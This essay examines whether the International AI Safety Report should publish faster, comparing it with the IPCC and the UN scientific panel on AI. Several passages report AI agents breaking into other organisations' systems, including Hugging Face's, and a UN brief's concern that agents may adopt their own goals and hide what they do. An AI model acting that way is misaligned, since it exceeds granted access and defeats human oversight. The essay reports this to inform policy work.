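Suppose a government starts drafting a law in early 2026 and the law takes effect two years later. Even a report updated daily would describe the AI of 2026 during drafting, while the law would apply to the AI of 2028. Over those two years, the time horizon grows elevenfold if it doubles every seven months, and 64-fold if it doubles every four. Only a forecast can help with this part of the gap, which faster publication doesn't reduce.

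A forecast doesn't have to be accurate to be useful here. If an official had still relied on the edition's 30-minute figure in November 2026, it would have been too low by a factor of about fifteen, compared with the estimate of seven hours. Applying the edition's own seven-month trend would still have given a figure that was too low, but only by a factor of four to five.

Forecasts can also give people time to prepare. The October update quoted a prediction by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly" (which the centre defines as a probability of at least 95%) make cyberattacks more effective and efficient. The centre reported a rise in attacks in November 2026 that confirmed this. Good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them, so an organisation that took the prediction seriously in 2025 had about a year to prepare, although it could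 not tell from the prediction when the rise would come or how steep it would be.

Extrapolating from a gradual trend works badly when a capability arrives suddenly. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, which models did much better once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

Forecasters can also miss something because nobody asked them about it. The projections in the edition's chapter on 2030 cover test scores, task lengths, computing power, electricity and the speed of research. None of them covers how often AI agents would break into other organisations' systems unprompted, which became a public issue within months of publication.

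## Whether the report should be faster, and what other bodies can do

When AI agents began breaking into other organisations' systems in 2026, governments needed a quick and trustworthy account of what had happened. The International AI Safety Report was between editions, and nobody had announced an update. A faster schedule would have helped. But some of the time spent on each edition goes into getting many countries and reviewers to support the text, and people disagree about how much that support is worth.

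### What wide agreement costs

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) argues that no single body could do everything governments want from such a report. The paper grew out of a workshop in July 2024, when only the interim version of the report existed. Ideally, it says, an assessment would come out at least once a year, cover every important issue, use current data and win over governments around the world. But each new country wants its own topics covered, and each new topic gives the talks another point on which to stall. Peer-reviewed research leaves out what AI companies know and haven't published, while using the companies' data means depending on firms that have commercial reasons to share selectively.

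Ireland's representative on the Expert Advisory Panel recorded a dissent to the interim version, saying that its general tone was "excessively negative". Pouget and colleagues pointed out that it covered only risks, although many countries care at least as much about benefits, and that most of the few dozen governments involved were those of rich countries. Fixing either problem would probably have delayed the report.

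The IPCC, the climate body that inspired Sunak's idea for the report, accepts a much longer delay. Representatives of 195 states approve its summary for policymakers line by line, and a full cycle takes five to seven years. Their approval makes it easier for governments to build the findings into national and international policy.

A six-year cycle would be far too slow for AI. One ending in December 2026 would have begun in December 2020, about two years before ChatGPT. Even if the time horizon doubled only every seven months, it would have grown more than a thousandfold over those six years. Such a body is also slow to set up. The IPCC took nearly ten years to establish and another two to produce its first report, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website.

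Government approval can also change the content. Critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise. Tony Oweke, who used to represent 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The equivalent body for biodiversity takes about three years and checks its summaries in less detail, but that is still too slow to cover the newest models.

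The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has since shown that experts from many countries can work quickly. At the United Nations briefing that launched its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, co-chair Maria Ressa said that 40 experts from 37 countries had written it in about a month and a half. She was most surprised that differences between nations were not the hardest part. The panel's speed weakens the trade-off but doesn't remove it, because the experts speak only for themselves. Pouget and colleagues were mainly worried about getting governments to accept the findings, which takes years.

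### Whether government backing is worth the wait

The case for going slowly is that a finding carries more weight when rival governments support it. An official in Beijing can dismiss a British assessment of AI risks more easily than one that China helped review. Bengio has said wider consensus is better.

The United States commented on earlier versions of the 2026 edition but declined to sign the final one, as Bengio confirmed when it was released. The US Department of Commerce, which the first edition had named, did not respond to a request for comment. Officials may have objected to something in the text, or the decision may have been part of a broader withdrawal from international commitments, since the United States had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January.

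If the United States was withdrawing in general, extra months of consultation would have achieved nothing. If it objected to the text, another round might have kept its support, but only by letting one government bargain over how the edition describes products made by that country's companies. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) puts the US share of computing power in the 500 largest AI clusters at 75%. Because that share is so large, US support is unusually valuable, but softening the text to win it would also do unusual harm.

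The United States' refusal to back the edition didn't stop or delay publication, because no government has to approve the text. Under the IPCC's rules, an American objection could have held up the summary. Publishing without government approval gives the report less authority but makes it faster, and in this case that tradeoff looks sensible. Government backing added only limited authority anyway, since the governments that backed the edition had only nominated people to comment on it.

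Consensus causes a further delay that the evidence cut-off doesn't show. Ressa called the UN panel's findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation before 40 people would accept them. New and alarming results are therefore likely to be included last. The need for consensus also keeps out alarming results that are wrong, which is a good reason to have at least one slow report.

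### Slow effects and fast ones

A yearly review may be enough for AI's effects on society. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains that new technology changes an economy only after people get access to it, firms adopt it and its use spreads. Each step takes time, because firms have to find a use for the technology, train staff and change how they work. Electricity, for example, took decades to reach most households.

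The evidence on jobs shows why monthly updates would add little. Studies have found a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages in Denmark. Bengio said at the United Nations briefing that such studies take one or two years, so researchers will not resolve this difference within a month.

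Long studies also describe old models. One that takes eighteen months can provide little evidence about a system released last spring, and a reader of a yearly report may get the result up to fourteen months after it comes out. A faster report could remove most of that fourteen-month delay, but it wouldn't shorten the study.

Some social effects of AI appear quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. In a panel discussion on 20 February 2026, Bengio gave AI's psychological effects as an example of something nobody could have imagined a year earlier (dig.watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, 2026). The agents that got into Hugging Face's systems were still in training and evaluation at OpenAI, so their effects didn't depend on households or firms adopting them. A yearly schedule therefore suits the chapter on jobs much better than those on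 cyberattacks and loss of control.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

A more basic objection is that governments shouldn't wait for the next report, however soon it comes. "Policy fails when it waits for evidence," Ressa said at the United Nations briefing, adding that it also fails when it acts without any. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments more bluntly not to wait.

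A journalist from the news agency AFP told the co-chairs that the IPCC had spent its early years explaining the science, that this hadn't worked, and that a panel that can't make recommendations might have the same problem. Bengio answered that facts and preferences are different, and that mixing them distorts the facts. The UN has therefore given the politics to a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Earlier in the year, Bengio had suggested a compromise for the Safety Report, in which scientists would set out policy options and their likely consequences without choosing between them.

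More frequent reports might make waiting easier, since another would always be due soon. The solution is to start with measures that produce evidence. Ressa proposed giving independent evaluators and official statisticians access to data on how people use AI, with privacy protections, so that they could measure its effects on work. Mandatory incident reporting would also produce evidence. Australia's government learned in September of a breach that had happened in June, a delay that more frequent reports could not have shortened.

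Acting early can still go wrong. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, warned in the February discussion that badly targeted rules can make citizens believe they are protected when they aren't. Her warning is a better argument against broad restrictions than against reporting rules, which are easier to correct if they are mistaken.

### The UN panel's first two publications

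The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. They first met on 3 March and published their preliminary report less than four months later. Its figures run through May, so its newest evidence was about a month old at publication, compared with two months for each full edition of the Safety Report.

The test scores had already moved a long way. The Safety Report's writers had given the best score on FrontierMath as 25% in October 2025, and the UN panel put it at 88%. On Humanity's Last Exam the best score had gone from 25% to 45%. (The FrontierMath figures may not be fully comparable. The panel gives 19% for January 2025, where the earlier article had about 10% for the start of that year.)

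The panel saved time by forgoing government review and approval of the text and by postponing wider consultation with outside experts until afterwards. It also wrote in a hurry. In the disclaimer, members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement with the findings, where they presumably meant "unanimous". This slip is harmless, but a similar error in a number would matter more.

The second publication from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was its first thematic brief, a short assessment of one urgent subject. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* came out on 21 September 2026 and dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The incidents had run from May to July, so governments had an assessment about seven weeks after they ended. The brief's web page lists its evidence as disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR and wider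 research. The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" and plans to post corrected versions at the same address.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives overlooked cybersecurity basics as the immediate lesson. The panel's more serious worry is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. It didn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. With one incident and a few sources to review, that seems an acceptable tradeoff for having an assessment while governments were still deciding how to respond.

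The brief also defines loss of control differently, as people being unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The Safety Report's definition requires that there is no clear way to regain control. An agent that people eventually stop might meet the brief's definition, because of the word "reliably", but not the Safety Report's. An official who reads both could easily conclude that the danger has grown when part of the change is in the wording. Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other, so the mismatch should be easy to fix.

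### Who can see what

Neither body tests models itself. Both rely on organisations that do, and some of those can see models before the public does.

| Body | Speed | Access to unreleased models | Independence | Government backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Yearly so far, plus two Key Updates in 2025 | None of its own | The chair decides the text; the UK pays | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated reviewers |
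| UN Scientific Panel | Yearly, plus briefs when needed | None of its own | Members serve in a personal capacity; the UN doesn't approve findings | The General Assembly created it and appointed its members |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests before and after release | Yes | Part of the UK government | One government |
| METR | Irregular updates, sometimes within weeks of a release | At some companies, on agreed terms | Nonprofit, but companies can redact | None |
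| Epoch AI | Frequent updates to public data | Mostly uses released models | Research group | None |

The fastest of these organisations have the least official standing. They can publish a measurement without asking any government, but ministers can also ignore it more easily. The UN panel partly solves this by collecting their work. Its chart of test scores uses Epoch AI's data, its references include METR's time horizon page as of 8 May, and the September brief draws on METR's investigation. Once someone has made a measurement, it can therefore reach every UN member state within weeks.

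The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that government experts mostly receive the testing data that developers choose to share. The UK AI Security Institute is better placed. In dig.watch's account of the February discussion, its director, Adam Beaumont, said the institute tests models before release and tries to break their safeguards afterwards. It also offers free software called Inspect that others can use to run evaluations. Beaumont wanted many outside evaluators, like auditors in accounting. But even a faster Safety Report couldn't include results that a developer had shared with the institute in confidence.

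None of these bodies is completely independent. Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Four days after the September brief, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Members have to disclose their interests, which lets readers judge those interests but doesn't remove them. A single government funds the Safety Report. These different weaknesses are an argument for keeping both the panel and the report.

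### Two reports, one chair

Pouget and colleagues had proposed two reports in 2024, but with the roles reversed. The UN would work closely with governments on a broad report that took several years. A separate body, led by scientists, would assess the risks of advanced AI every year. They warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might weaken the material on risk and still fail to win governments' support.

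The UN chose the scientific process anyway. According to Oweke, developing countries had wanted a loose link to governments, and richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. As a result, the UN panel is now the faster of the two, and it dealt with the year's clearest case of agents escaping control while the Safety Report published nothing. The September brief doesn't look weakened, but it is much less clear whether governments will act on it.

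The Safety Report narrowed its scope partly to avoid repeating the UN panel's work, and the UN panel cites the 2026 edition for several points, including the evidence dilemma. A conclusion that appears in both reports is therefore not necessarily more certain, since one may only be quoting the other.

The two reports also overlap: both cover unreliable safety tests, deceptive models, cyberattacks and the lack of good methods for controlling agents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* answers a question about duplication by stating that the panel fills a gap no existing body addresses. It contrasts the panel with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives" and doesn't mention the Safety Report, which had published two full editions by the time the panel first met.

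The UN panel's report and the Safety Report may clash in 2027. The panel's next annual report is due for a meeting in New York in May, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. A third edition of the Safety Report, if there is one, would probably appear for the Geneva summit in June. Bengio would be leading two large assessments of much the same evidence, a few weeks apart. Pouget and colleagues recommended that the two projects share advisers and staff, but warned that too close a connection could slow the independent one. The Safety Report project has published nothing since February, which fits that warning but could equally be due to money or the wait for a new mandate.

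It would make more sense to stagger the two reports. The UN panel could cover incidents in its briefs, and the Safety Report could publish its detailed technical chapters about six months after each UN annual report. Governments would then get a major assessment twice a year for roughly the same work. However, the Safety Report would lose its link to the summits, which have given it deadlines and much of its audience.

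### Using AI to write faster

The writers could also use AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that AI-assisted screening of research papers may have cut workloads by roughly 60% in some settings. The likely source in its reference list is a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Dentistry* about choosing articles for systematic reviews. Screening, which means sorting papers into relevant and irrelevant ones, is only the first part of the writers' work.

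Most of the time spent on the Safety Report goes to planning and to waiting for governments, companies and civil-society groups to agree on their comments, each of which takes months. AI could sort those comments, check references and help copyedit, which might cut a few weeks from the nine weeks between the evidence cut-off and publication. It can't replace the reviewers, because the report's authority depends on people and institutions having read the text themselves.

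Software would be more useful between editions. It could collect new test scores and time horizons as they appear and flag sentences in the latest edition that no longer match them. A few of the writers could then approve corrections every month. This would work well for numbers but much less well for judgements, such as whether a new result changes the balance between attackers and defenders. The writers would also need to check the output closely, because the tools would come from the companies whose models the report assesses.
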